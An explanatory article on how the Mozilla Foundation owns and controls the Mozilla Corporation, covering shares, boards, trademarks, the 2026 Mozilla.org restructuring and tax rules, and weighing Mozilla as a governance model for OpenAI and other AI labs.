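# The Mozilla Foundation and Mozilla Corporation as a model for nonprofit control of AI labs

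## Mozilla's charity-owned company and its place in the OpenAI debate

The Mozilla Foundation is a California charity, founded in July 2003, that supports the open-source project behind the Firefox web browser. In August 2005 it moved the browser business into a new company, the Mozilla Corporation, which pays ordinary corporate income tax. The Foundation held all of the Corporation's shares at its creation. People who call Mozilla a model for AI labs mean this pairing of a charity with a company it owns outright. In June 2026 another nonprofit, Mozilla.org, became fully operational to oversee strategy, resources and the brand across the Mozilla organisations, according to Morrison Foerster (2026), the law firm that advised on its creation.

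The comparison with AI labs comes from the history of OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* recounts that in 2019 OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The subsidiary is called OpenAI Group and the nonprofit is called the OpenAI Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

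The public argument began in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within days, after employees threatened to leave. A charity had tried to use its control over a very valuable company and had failed. People looked to Mozilla, among other examples, for a charity that had managed better, or at least for proof that OpenAI's structure was not unique.

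### Charities, owners and taxable subsidiaries

A US charity here means an organisation that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. It pays no income tax on the proceeds of its charitable work, and its donors can usually deduct their gifts. It has no owners, so there are no shareholders to collect dividends, sell their stakes or vote out the directors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in May 2026 as an expert witness for Elon Musk, the OpenAI co-founder who was suing the company. Piedmont Exedra reported that he told the jury a nonprofit's directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, whereas a business pursues profit for its owners. Tax law also has rules against private benefit, which bar insiders from using a charity's resources for their own gain. Samuel Handwerger, in Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Musk-OpenAI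 Trial Puts Nonprofit Law in Spotlight* (2026), called these "old, sleepy rules" and thought the whole Musk case depended on them.

Charities may still trade, and many do, but they can owe tax on the income when the trade is very profitable and only loosely linked to their charitable purpose. For that reason, Tim Mooney describes running a highly profitable enterprise inside a charity as inefficient under tax law in *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-profit LLCs*, a post for the advocacy group Alliance for Justice.

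A charity can move its commercial activity into a taxable subsidiary. It sets up an ordinary company, takes the shares and chooses the board. The company signs the contracts, sells the product and pays tax on its profits. It can keep the remaining profit or pass it to the charity. The charity keeps its tax exemption and controls the company through its shares. However, it can also sell those shares. If the company needs capital, the charity can bring in investors by giving up part of its stake, which it could never do with itself because a charity has no owner. OpenAI brought in investors this way, while Mozilla announced in 2005 that it would not.

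### The 2005 reorganisation

By the summer of 2005, Firefox had passed 75 million downloads and was approaching 10 percent of worldwide internet usage, according to the press release in which Mozilla (2005) announced the new company on 3 August. The two-year-old Foundation gave the browser away, but its tens of millions of users were valuable to search companies, and the Foundation was already earning some money through arrangements with them. In the release, Mozilla described this commercial value as an unintended by-product of building a browser with enough users to keep web standards open. It said the revenue, if managed carefully, might make the project self-sustaining.

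Mitchell Baker, who had been president of the Foundation and became president of the Corporation, explained the problem most plainly. Lawyers understood reasonably well how nonprofit law applied to museums, universities and traditional charities, but a charity distributing consumer software was new, and how the law applied to it was still being worked out. The Foundation therefore found it hard to tell which commercial relationships made sense, how to structure them, and which ways of earning money were inappropriate. A taxable company had more legal freedom. Baker's argument was that the legal limits were uncertain, not that the law forbade a charity to run a browser business.

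Frank Hecker, who had chaired the committee advising the Foundation's board on the change, also gave a reason unrelated to tax. Mozilla pursued its mission through both its open-source project and its finished products, but its attention had shifted from the project, which came first before the Foundation existed, to the products after Firefox took off. Having a separate organisation for each would keep either from being neglected. The products also needed paid staff for work that volunteers could not be relied on to do, such as testing, documentation and interface design.

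Hecker also considered three alternatives. The Foundation could have spun the business off as an independent for-profit company. That might well have made money, but nothing would have guaranteed that the money served the project's public purpose, even though volunteers had done much of the work that made Firefox valuable. Turning down the commercial opportunities would have removed the worry, but also the income. A second tax-exempt body would have had less leeway to make business deals. The remaining option was a taxable company wholly owned by the charity. Hecker conceded that this would make it more complicated to balance public and commercial interests, but he was reassured that Mozilla had dealt with that problem since its start inside Netscape, a for-profit company.

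The promises that went with the structure matter most for AI labs. The Corporation would have no outside investors, would grant no stock or stock options to employees or anyone else, and would not be listed on a stock market or sold. Baker said the Corporation was not an investment vehicle. Hecker presented all of this as following from sole ownership, which is nearly right. Sole ownership meant that no one else could force a sale, but it did not by itself stop the Foundation from choosing one. The promise not to sell therefore depended on the intentions of whoever sat on the Foundation's board and on how charity law would have treated the deal.

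According to Mozilla's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, which accompanied the announcement, the Corporation started with approximately 36 employees, most of whom came from the Foundation. The Foundation was left with three, including Hecker, who worked half-time. It kept responsibility for the open-source project's governance, source code and policies, while the Corporation took over the products and the related marketing, sponsorships and distribution.

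The Foundation's board appointed the Corporation's board, and Baker sat on both. Brendan Eich, another Foundation director, became the Corporation's chief technical officer, so two of the Foundation's five directors also held senior posts in the company it owned. Mozilla promised that all income would further the Foundation's goals, whether the Foundation or the Corporation kept it. This promise covered what the income was for, but did not require any set share of profits to go to the Foundation.

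### Who cited Mozilla, and for what

When people bring up Mozilla in arguments about OpenAI, three claims tend to appear together: that a charity may lawfully control a large business, as many do; that this arrangement is stable; and that OpenAI should copy Mozilla. These claims need quite different evidence, and most people who mention Mozilla are making only the first.

Mooney gave a typical response in the weeks after Altman's return. For readers puzzled that ChatGPT could belong to a charity, Mooney listed organisations that had done something similar for years. Mozilla comes first, followed by the foundations behind TED talks, the Burning Man Project with its festival company, the Sierra Club's outings business and the Nature Conservancy's investment unit. The list shows that a charity can own a business, but the examples differ greatly. The outings business and the investment unit are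 sidelines to the work of large organisations, while the Mozilla Corporation makes the product Mozilla is known for.

Angeli Patel, who directs the Berkeley Center for Law and Business, made a similar point in May 2025, when OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s New Corporate Structure Sets Up a Tangled Legal Future, Experts Say*, Patel says dual boards were "not necessarily a new thing", citing Mozilla and Hershey, the chocolate maker whose majority shareholder is a trust. But Patel also described a clear conflict between OpenAI's original mission and its commercial goals, which appeared to weigh more.

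OpenAI's side used the Mozilla comparison in the Musk trial in May 2026. Musk's lawyers had likened OpenAI's for-profit arm to a museum gift shop, which ought not to outgrow the museum. Daniel Hemel, a tax law professor at New York University testifying for OpenAI, replied that gift shops are usually part of the museum itself, and that OpenAI's company was the main vehicle for the nonprofit's mission, as the Mozilla Corporation was for the Mozilla Foundation. AIChief's *Museum Gift Shop Metaphor* gives this account, summarising live coverage by The Verge. Another AIChief item, *NYU Law Prof David Hemel Takes Expert Witness Stand*, which gets his first name wrong, reports that Hemel called for-profit affiliates "very much the norm" for substantial nonprofits and cited Mozilla as an example of an affiliate that is large relative to its parent.

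The founding documents support Hemel's point about size, with 36 employees against three. In the same testimony, Local News Matters reported, Hemel said that 92% of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. Yet in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Taking Open Source Into the AI Era*, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, says that foundations owning companies aligned with their purpose are common in Europe, naming Lego, Ikea and Bosch, but unusual in North America, where other companies and governments have trouble understanding them. The two claims are compatible because the 92% includes charities such as a hospital with a small taxable affiliate, which has little in common with a charity whose mission runs mainly through one company. Hemel's figure shows that the legal form is common, while Surman's remark concerns the way Mozilla and OpenAI use it, which has few American precedents.

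Differences in ownership, as well as size, weaken the analogy. Mozilla's charity began with all of the company, while OpenAI's came out of the 2025 restructuring with 26%. Alnoor Ebrahim, in Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026), thought that share low enough to require an explanation. Hemel, whom Compass Lexecon (2026) lists among the experts retained by OpenAI's side, testified that most of the nonprofits in the sample had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's has. He may be right, but Mozilla in 2005 cannot have been one of the weaker cases on ownership. The court never had to settle any of this because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. As University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* points out, that verdict leaves the question of purpose undecided.

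The case for stability comes largely from Mozilla itself. In December 2023, days after OpenAI presented its new board, the Foundation added four directors. *Mozilla adds 4 new directors from diverse backgrounds to its nonprofit board* (MacLellan, 2023), published in Fortune, reported that Mozilla was positioning itself as a company that had successfully balanced social and market interests. Surman objected to the makeup of OpenAI's board, saying it represented "the tiniest possible slice of humanity". MacLellan mentioned more or less in passing that Mozilla's structure differs from OpenAI's because its charity and its company each have a board.

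That contrast bears on the OpenAI crisis. According to an analysis in INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, OpenAI's independent directors had signed up to oversee a simple nonprofit but ended up with a company inside it, and the two lacked distinct missions, boards or fiduciary duties. Mozilla's Foundation and Corporation have separate boards, but Mozilla deliberately gave them the same mission.

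By the end of 2023 the Corporation had lasted eighteen years, which is some evidence for the model. But it did not face the same kind of pressure as OpenAI's board, because no investor had a stake to protect and, under the 2005 terms, no employee held stock that a boardroom fight could make worthless. By contrast, OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, agreed in court that he had held equity worth more than $10 million, Local News Matters reported. Mozilla still had internal strains. Surman told MIT Sloan Management Review that people across the group differed in incentives, daily priorities and pay expectations, and that Mozilla was building a nonprofit holding-company function to keep them aligned.

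There is surprisingly little support for the claim that OpenAI should copy Mozilla. Surman came closest, but he welcomed experiments with board structure at Mozilla, Anthropic, the Wikimedia Foundation and the WordPress Foundation without recommending any one of them as a blueprint. When the Mozilla Foundation returned to the subject in autumn 2024, it treated OpenAI's drift towards for-profit status as a warning about what investors can do to a mission. According to Tech Brew's *Mozilla wants to start a conversation about who controls AI* (2024), its remedy was "public AI": public funding for open infrastructure and research, antitrust action, financial incentives and protections for workers. None of these concerns who should own an AI lab. Mooney expected charities to keep pairing with companies but doubted that anyone would replicate OpenAI's version. Hemel invoked Mozilla to defend the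 structure OpenAI already had.

Commentators compared OpenAI with Mozilla only occasionally, usually in a single sentence and often alongside Hershey. Much of the debate used other benchmarks. The Not For Private Gain campaign, which had pressed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, judged the outcome against OpenAI's own charitable mission in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Legal scholars have tended to compare AI companies with one another. Fan and Nguyen examine OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, while Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) examines Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lévesque concludes that all three, whatever their legal form, end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest, and attributes this to the cost of building AI and the fundraising it requires. All three have outside shareholders, so the finding cannot show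 whether full ownership by a charity would have prevented this or simply left the lab without the money.

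## Setting up charitable control of a company

A charity can own a company outright and still know little about what the company is doing, or have no practical way to object. In 2005 the Foundation's means of control were the shares, the right to choose directors, the brand names and a very small staff of its own. It held the shares and the names directly until June 2026, when both passed to Mozilla.org.

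### Shares

The Mozilla Corporation was first registered as M. F. Technologies. The Mozilla Foundation's *Articles of Incorporation of M. F. Technologies* (2005) allowed it to issue up to 1,000 shares, all of one class. Because each share carried both votes and a right to profits, the Corporation could not sell equity to investors without also giving them votes.

Nothing in the Corporation's articles stopped the Foundation from selling its shares. In California, a company's directors can also generally issue authorised shares without asking existing shareholders, so an outsider might have acquired any of the 1,000 authorised shares that the Foundation had not taken up. The news site MozillaZine therefore overstated the protection when it reported at the time that no other company could possibly buy a stake, in a passage that the wiki article *Mozilla Corporation* reproduces. A charity that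 wants to bind its successors needs a restriction that they cannot lift by themselves, such as a requirement for the state attorney general's consent.

A nonprofit could instead sell a minority stake in its company and keep a majority, but for the Mozilla Foundation this would have given up more control than it seems. The Foundation's *Bylaws of M.F. Technologies* allowed cumulative voting, which gives each shareholder votes equal to their shares multiplied by the number of board seats, and lets them put all those votes behind one candidate. If the Foundation had sold 300 of 1,000 shares while the board had three seats, the investor could have cast 900 votes for one person. The Foundation would have had 2,100 votes, or 700 for each of three candidates, so the investor would have been sure of a seat. In general, a shareholder needs just over 1/(N+1) of the shares to guarantee one of N seats,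 which is just over a quarter for a board of three and just over an eighth for a board of seven.

The same bylaws would then have protected the investor's director, because a majority shareholder cannot remove an individual director if the votes against removal would have been enough to elect that person under cumulative voting. The Foundation could still have removed the entire board, but the investor would have won the seat back at the next election. The Foundation's full control over the board's membership therefore depended on no other shareholder having a large enough stake to elect a director.

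By contrast, OpenAI's nonprofit keeps formal governance authority over the company with a minority stake, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Such control rests on special rights, which investors can bargain over in each funding round. If the charity's control weakens, it will probably do so gradually, through a new class of stock or a staff option plan that looks reasonable when the charity agrees to it.

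### Boards

Under the bylaws, the Foundation, as sole shareholder, elected the Corporation's directors at each annual shareholders' meeting and could remove any or all of them at any time without giving a reason. The Corporation's board chose the officers each year and could dismiss them with or without cause, but the Foundation had no power to dismiss the chief executive.

The Foundation could still have had the chief executive dismissed quickly, because the bylaws allowed shareholders to act by written consent, without a meeting or notice. It could have signed a document removing the whole Corporation board and electing another. The new directors could have dismissed the chief executive the same day if they all agreed in writing, or met on 48 hours' notice if they did not. Leaving dismissals to the board kept the charity out of routine management, and it also meant that the Foundation had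 to persuade or remove its own appointees before it could remove an executive.

A 2006 change to the Corporation's bylaws, which matters to anyone copying them, stopped the board from enlarging itself. Originally, either the shareholder or the Corporation's board could set the number of directors, anywhere from two to seven, and the remaining directors could fill most vacancies. A board of three could therefore have expanded to seven and chosen the four new directors. The Foundation could have removed a board packed this way, but the change made that unnecessary. On 19 October the Foundation voted to expand the board from three to four, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Amendment No. 1 to Bylaws of Mozilla Corporation* (2006). Three weeks later the Corporation's directors unanimously gave up their own power to change the number, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Certificate of Second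 Amendment to the Bylaws of Mozilla Corporation* (2006).

The Foundation's control had other weak points. If it failed to hold an election, the existing directors stayed on. The Corporation's board could amend most of the bylaws without asking the Foundation, although the Foundation could reverse any change. This also left the mission less secure, because the bylaws stated that the company's primary purpose was to advance the Foundation's objectives, while the articles, which are harder to change, allowed almost any lawful business.

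Mozilla could also have reserved certain decisions for the charity, such as large acquisitions, the annual budget or the closure of a major product, but the bylaws did not do this. The Corporation's board ran the business, except for matters on which California law requires a shareholder vote. This arrangement seems sensible for a browser company. A charity that exists partly to stop a company from doing something dangerous would probably want a veto over that action, because replacing the directors afterwards would be too late.

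### Trademarks

The Foundation kept the Mozilla and Firefox names and licensed them to the Corporation for a fee. US register data in two trademark directory entries reflect this division. *MOZILLA FOUNDATION* lists Firefox and Mozilla as the charity's marks, and *MOZILLA CORPORATION* lists less prominent names that the company held itself, including MDN, its documentation site for web developers.

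The names were unusually valuable because the software was free to copy. In its 2005 FAQ, Mozilla said outsiders could distribute products based on its code under their own brands, but anything called Firefox had to follow its trademark policy. If the Corporation had defied its owner, the Foundation could have revoked the licence and given the name users recognised to another developer working from the same code. The Corporation would still have had its engineers and contracts.

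This control has the advantage of not depending on the shares, so a charity that had sold most of its company could still own the brand. But buyers know this and would want a permanent licence before they paid much. Revoking the licence would also have cut off the Foundation's own income and confused millions of users, so the threat was credible only in a dispute so serious that the Foundation would rather damage Firefox than leave it with the Corporation. As long as the Foundation owned all the shares, replacing the directors would have been quicker and less damaging. The Corporation still ships the browser under the Firefox name, so nobody knows how revocation would have worked.

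If the charity instead assigns the names to the company, the business is simpler to finance, but the charity has one fewer safeguard. Even if the charity keeps the trademark, the licence could be so long and so hard to end that ownership gives it no leverage, and this would be hard to see from outside.

### Staff and information

The Foundation was weakest in staff who could oversee the company. Its three employees, Hecker, Gervase Markham and Zak Greant, were to look after the open-source project, which left little time to scrutinize a browser business. A board that meets a few times a year depends on what managers choose to tell it, but employees of the charity can read the contracts, talk to the engineers and warn the board when the managers' account looks wrong.

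The bylaws did not help, because as long as the Corporation had no more than 100 shareholders, they waived the annual report that California companies normally send to shareholders. Small companies often do this, and a shareholder can still demand to see the books, but only a shareholder that knows what to ask for will benefit. The Foundation did get audited accounts, and its index of public records lists audited financial statements for every year from 2005 to 2022. These would reveal a financial shortfall, but not whether the Corporation was neglecting users' privacy to please a search partner.

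Mozilla had another source of information that few charities can match, because the Corporation's programmers worked in the open, alongside volunteers and employees of other companies, under project rules that the Foundation set. Outsiders could see the code and complain about it. Even so, technical leadership moved to the company with Eich in 2005 and has stayed there. In December 2026 Mozilla listed Bobby Holley, the Corporation's chief technology officer for Firefox, as the final decision-maker on technical matters.

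The Foundation has no members, so volunteers could not vote out its directors either. The hacktivis.me blog post *Mozilla Foundation has no members* quotes the relevant clause in the bylaws and complains that regular contributors have no voice in the Foundation's decisions. That description is accurate, though many charities have no members, and membership would have brought its own risk of capture. Still, without members, all these controls were only as good as the judgement of a few people whom nobody outside the Foundation had elected.

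### The controls in practice

As of December 2023, the Foundation had never used its power to remove a Corporation director. This is weaker evidence than it looks, either for or against the Foundation's control, because directors came up for election every year and the Foundation could quietly drop one by not re-electing them. A long run without removals is consistent with two boards that mostly agreed, but also with a Foundation board too close to the company to object. Mozilla's board has also never had to test whether it could enforce a contested decision, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit board fired its chief executive in November 2023 and was unable to keep him out.

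The closure of Firefox OS, Mozilla's operating system for phones, provides a little more evidence of the Foundation's influence. Mozilla closed it in 2015 after consulting the Foundation's board. The consultation shows that the Foundation had a voice in a major strategic decision, but not that it could have prevented the closure, since the bylaws gave it no veto over products. To keep Firefox OS against the Corporation's wishes, the Foundation would have needed to replace directors. The closure also didn't involve the Foundation asking the Corporation to give up something profitable, which would have been a better test of its control.

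The overlap between the boards is the most awkward part of Mozilla's record. The Foundation's board consisted of Baker and Eich, who were now running the Corporation, and three other directors: Mitch Kapor as chairman, Brian Behlendorf and Joichi Ito (Mozilla Foundation, 2005). The Corporation's directors were Baker, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Christopher Blizzard, who had just left the Foundation's board. The people overseeing the company therefore knew it well, which partly made up for the missing staff. Kapor, Behlendorf and Ito could outvote the two executives, but would have had to do so in their presence.

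Baker then held the top jobs at both organizations. An archived page of the Mozilla Foundation shows her chairing its board, with Eich still among the six directors. She was also the Corporation's chief executive until January 2008 and again from 2020 to February 2024. In those years she chaired the board of the charity that was supposed to oversee her as chief executive. Her pay rose from about $2.5 million in 2018 to more than $6.9 million in 2022, and under the bylaws the Corporation's board set officers' salaries. This does not show that the Foundation's other directors failed to do their job, but an outsider could not tell whether they had done it, which is a serious defect in a structure that depends on public trust. Baker left both boards in February 2025, when Mozilla appointed new chairs for the Foundation, the Corporation and its AI start-up, Mozilla.ai, according to the LWN notice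 *Mozilla announces leadership updates and next chapter*.

OpenAI has gone much further in sharing directors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that in January 2026 its nonprofit and its company had all but one board member in common. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation described them as tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". A shared board solves the information problem, because the charity's directors know whatever the company's directors know, but it also means the two bodies can hardly disagree. If the charity ought to refuse something the company wants, nearly the same people have to argue both sides, and the public would never see one board vote against the other. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring, they acknowledged concerns about independence and attached oversight conditions.

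Bell's preferred precedent was the conversion of California's nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s, which created foundations funded from the insurers' wealth but governed by independent boards. Their purpose was to make grants, and they did not direct the insurers. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls drug companies and has a fully independent board, is closer to what a lab's charity would need. Surman told MIT Sloan Management Review that Mozilla had studied it closely.

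Ben Parr, who had helped to separate a company from a nonprofit, gave the opposite advice in an opinion piece for The Information after Altman's return. He recommended separate boards, as at Mozilla, but thought the nonprofit should influence the company's fate without controlling it. This has some merit, because a board that holds formal control but cannot use it without wrecking the company may be worse off than one that never claimed it. Investors will also put up more money if no charity can overrule them. The advice suits a nonprofit whose main work lies elsewhere and which mostly wants income and a chance to be heard, but not one that owns an AI lab in order to be able to block its decisions. Such a nonprofit most needs its powers when the company's managers are unwilling to listen, and influence alone does not work then.

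### Mozilla.org and the 2026 change

Until June 2026 the Foundation both owned the companies and made charitable grants. In its last annual report before the change, Mozilla described the Foundation as owning and controlling a family of social purpose businesses. By then the family was much larger than in 2005 and included the Corporation; MZLA, which makes the Thunderbird email program; Mozilla.ai; a venture fund; and a data-sharing platform.

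Mozilla gave coordination as the main reason for creating Mozilla.org. In Mozilla's *The web is evolving. So are we*, the announcement of the new body, it compared Mozilla.org to a strategic endowment for all the organisations. A small team had been growing inside the Foundation since 2025, and it moved across once Mozilla.org had its own tax exemption. Money was a motive as well. On its wiki, Mozilla says the growth strategy behind the change is meant to secure its financial stability along with its mission. The same page gives the new division of powers:

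| | Until June 2026 | Since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the Corporation | Foundation | Mozilla.org |
| Main trademarks | Foundation | Mozilla.org |
| Strategy and funding across the group | Foundation | Mozilla.org |
| Philanthropic grants | Foundation | Foundation |

The page does not specify who now elects the Corporation's directors. The bylaws give that right to the shareholder, so it passed to Mozilla.org with the shares unless Mozilla has changed the bylaws. The Foundation's remaining control comes from appointing a majority of Mozilla.org's board. It also includes Mozilla.org in its consolidated accounts, and Mozilla still describes the whole group as under the Foundation's umbrella.

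"The Mozilla model" now means two things. In the 2005 version, a charity owned the company directly and could replace its board with one signature. In the 2026 version, the Foundation has to work through Mozilla.org. If the Foundation objected to something the Corporation was doing and Mozilla.org did not, it would first need to change the majority on Mozilla.org's board. That board could then replace the Corporation's directors, who could dismiss the chief executive. A nonprofit has no shares, so the Foundation's power to change Mozilla.org's board depends entirely on Mozilla.org's own rules. Anyone copying the arrangement would have to settle whether the Foundation can remove its appointees before their terms end, and who can amend the rule that lets it appoint them.

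The two boards currently overlap so much that a fight between them is hard to imagine. Of the six Foundation directors Mozilla listed in July 2026, five were also among the nine Mozilla.org directors it listed in August. The sixth, Surman, is Mozilla.org's president. He sits on the board that appoints most of the directors who supervise him, which in effect recreates Baker's old conflict of interest one level higher in the organization. His conflict is milder than Baker's was because he has one vote in six and does not chair the Corporation.

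Oversight of the Corporation looks better than in 2005. None of its current executives sits on any of the three boards. Two Mozilla.org directors, Kerry Cooper and Kristin Skogen Lund, are on the Corporation's six-person board. Cooper chairs the board, and the two hold two of the three seats on its audit committee. Surman described this system of cross-appointments while Mozilla was still planning it. It gives the owner a regular source of information that the Foundation's three employees could not have provided. The owner also has its own full-time executives, employed through a management company. However, the Corporation's own finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, played a key role in the restructuring that gave it a new owner.

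The change suggests that running a group of companies had become a separate job, too large to leave to a charity whose staff spent their days on fellowships and grants. It does not show that the earlier controls had failed, and Mozilla has not suggested that the Foundation had lost control of the Corporation. The change also reversed who depends on whom for money. Mozilla.org now pays the Foundation an annual operating grant, so the charity that is meant to hold Mozilla.org to account relies on it for part of its budget.

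## Moving profits to the charity and keeping its tax exemption

Before Mozilla.org began paying its operating grant in 2026, the Foundation received browser money directly from the Corporation. Federal tax law treats each kind of payment differently, and choosing the wrong kind can cost a charity more than the tax on the payment.

### Why the business sits in a separate company

A charity can owe tax on unrelated business income. The IRS page *Unrelated business income* defines this as income from a business that the charity carries on regularly and that serves the charity's purpose only by supplying money. A charity with an AI lab therefore cannot make chatbot subscriptions charitable by spending the proceeds on safety research. It would have to show that the sales themselves advanced its purpose.

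Losing the exemption is a more serious risk than the tax. A charity must operate mainly for charitable purposes, and it can lose its exemption if its unrelated business outgrows everything else it does. Mozilla would have been at high risk, since in 2006 the group took in $61.5 million from search companies and $92,602 in donations, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2007).

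Under the Internal Revenue Code, a charity that exists primarily for fundamental research, and makes the results freely available, owes no tax on income from research it performs for others. An AI lab probably couldn't rely on this exclusion to do without a company, because selling access to a finished model is different from doing research for a client, and a lab that keeps its methods secret would struggle to show that its results are freely available.

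A taxable subsidiary protects the exemption because courts generally treat its business as its own and not the charity's. In *Moline Properties v. Commissioner* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a corporation is a separate taxpayer from its owner if it has a business purpose or carries on business. The IRS can still attribute the subsidiary's activities to the charity if the subsidiary is in substance the charity's arm or agent, but owning all the shares and choosing the directors is not enough to make it one. Attribution becomes a risk when the charity runs the subsidiary day to day, or when the two mix their money and deal with each other on terms that unrelated parties would refuse.

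This will constrain a charity that owns an AI lab for safety reasons, because it wants to know a lot and intervene early. A veto over a few major decisions is ordinary for an owner and should do no harm, but managing each product release from the charity's offices might. The Mozilla Foundation and Mozilla Corporation shared directors, but the Corporation billed the Foundation for services. The Mozilla Foundation's *Form 990* (2022), the annual return that charities file with the IRS, lists the Corporation as one of the Foundation's five highest-paid contractors in 2021, at $321,874.

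### A dividend or a licence fee

Suppose the company has $100 of profit that it wants to pass to the charity. If it pays a dividend, it first pays $21 in federal corporate tax (21%, ignoring state taxes) and then distributes the remaining $79. The Internal Revenue Code does not count dividends as unrelated business income, so the charity keeps all $79 unless it borrowed to buy the shares.

If the company instead pays $100 to use the charity's trademark, it can deduct the fee as a business expense, so it owes no tax on that money. The Code also excludes royalties from the charity's taxable income, so without another rule the $100 would go untaxed and charities could use such fees to avoid tax on their companies' profits. Section 512(b)(13) is meant to prevent this. It applies when the charity owns more than half of the company's stock, by vote or by value, and it covers interest, annuities,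 royalties and rent, but not dividends. The charity must count the payment as unrelated business income to the extent that it reduces the company's "net unrelated income". In the simplest case, the charity owes $21 and keeps $79, the same amount it would keep from a dividend.

However, net unrelated income can be much smaller than profit. It is the part of the company's taxable income that would be unrelated business income if the company were a charity with its parent's purposes. If a literacy charity's company earns all its money teaching adults to read, none of its income counts as unrelated, so the charity owes no tax on the fee and the company still deducts it.

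Congress also made an exception for payments under a binding written contract in effect on 17 August 2006, or under a renewal on substantially similar terms, according to the IRS's *Publication 598*. The charity owes tax only on the part of these payments above the price unrelated parties would have agreed, plus a penalty of 20% of that excess. The exception was temporary at first, but Congress later made it permanent for payments received after 2014, according to the IRS's *Tax on Unrelated Business Income of Exempt Organizations* (2017).

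| How $100 of profit reaches a controlling charity | Company's tax | Charity's tax | Charity keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | $21 | $0 | $79 |
| Licence fee, business wholly unrelated | $0 | $21 | $79 |
| Licence fee, business wholly related | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Market-price fee under a qualifying 2006 contract | $0 | $0 | $100 |

A fee is more dependable than a dividend, even when both would leave the charity with the same amount. The company owes the fee under a contract, in good years and bad, but it pays a dividend only if its board declares one.

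### The 2024 fees and the missing tax

In 2024, when the Foundation still owned the trademarks, the Corporation paid $22.6 million in licence fees. That was about 4.5% of the $498.2 million in royalties in the group's audited accounts for the year. The Corporation's current income tax, meaning the tax due for that year, was $53.7 million, more than twice the fees. The Foundation's was $0.47 million.

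Federal tax on all the fees would have been about $4.7 million. Even if the whole $0.47 million was federal tax, it corresponds to about $2.2 million of taxable income, a tenth of the fees. Deductions might explain some of the gap, but the Mozilla Foundation probably treated most of the fees as excluded from tax, as it did on its 2021 return. Of $20.0 million in licensing royalties that year, it reported $1.64 million, or 8%, as unrelated business revenue and excluded the other $18.37 million.

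The return does not give the grounds for this split. The 2006 exception might explain it, since the Corporation was a year old and could have had a qualifying licence. But a market-price fee under such a contract would be entirely tax-free, and an overpriced one would bring the penalty, so the exception explains a taxable share of 8% only if some of the fees fell outside the old contract. The payment history also makes this explanation less likely. In 2011 the Foundation reported no royalties and only $31,602 of programme-service revenue, the line on which the fees now appear. Mozilla's IRS filings show that line rising to $2.7 million in 2012 and $6.1 million in 2013. Unless the Foundation had classed earlier payments as gifts, an unchanged 2006 contract would have had to yield almost nothing for years and then millions.

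The rule about net unrelated income fits better, because it would normally produce a partial figure. On this reading, about 92% of the Corporation's income would have been exempt from tax if the Foundation had earned it directly, either because the browser serves the charitable purpose or because search payments are royalties. The Foundation reported no unrelated business income for 2017 or 2018, $462 for 2019 and $596,068 for 2020, which could reflect newer products with a weaker link to the mission. The filings do not settle the question, and the licence, which might, is not in the Mozilla Foundation's index of public documents.

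On the 2021 proportions, moving another $100 of the Corporation's taxable profit to the Foundation as fees would have saved the Corporation $21 in tax and cost the Foundation less than $2. Such fees are limited because the IRS can challenge a price that unrelated parties would not have agreed to, and because the Corporation needs cash of its own.

The Foundation also seems to have received dividends from Mozilla's companies. Its investment income rose from $0.5 million in 2021 to $20.9 million in 2022 and $37.6 million in 2023, then fell to $6.8 million in 2024. The 2023 figure was twice the $18.6 million in royalties that Mozilla reported from the Corporation and other Mozilla entities that year. The Foundation began 2022 with total assets of $77 million, and this line of its tax return excludes gains from selling investments, so its savings could hardly have earned that much.

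### The IRS audit of 2008–2012

The Foundation's dispute with the IRS was about search income it received directly, before the Corporation took over the contracts in August 2005. That income was $4.4 million in 2004, or 76% of the Foundation's revenue, according to The Register's *Firefox millions*.

The Foundation had two arguments for paying no tax on this income. Its 2004 return said that the arrangement with a search provider helped to spread the browser and so made the internet more accessible, in effect claiming that the income was related to its purpose. The Register questioned how a search box helped to spread a browser. The Foundation's accounts relied on the second argument, a legal opinion that the payments were royalties. The search companies were paying for a place in Firefox, which one could describe either as payment for the use of valuable property or as a charge for advertising.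 The Foundation acknowledged that there was no direct legal authority on such payments to nonprofits. It did treat its commissions from Amazon's affiliate scheme as unrelated income, and owed $147,000 in tax on them for 2005.

The Foundation set aside money for the tax but was confident enough not to reserve any for penalties. It reserved $1.9 million for 2004, about 43% of that year's search income and roughly what full federal and state tax would have cost. It added $11.3 million for 2005, which at the same rate implies about $26 million of search income in the months before the handover. With interest, the reserve had reached $14.8 million by the end of 2007.

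The handover stopped the problem from growing and gave Mozilla certainty, but the Corporation paid tax on income that the Foundation's own lawyers believed a charity could have received tax-free. The tax for 2006 was $19.1 million.

The IRS opened its review in 2008 and settled in 2012. The Foundation paid $1.5 million, and Baker announced that $15 million held in reserve was now available for its mission. The reserve was nearly three times what the Foundation had spent in 2011, so the four-year wait may have hurt it more than the payment.

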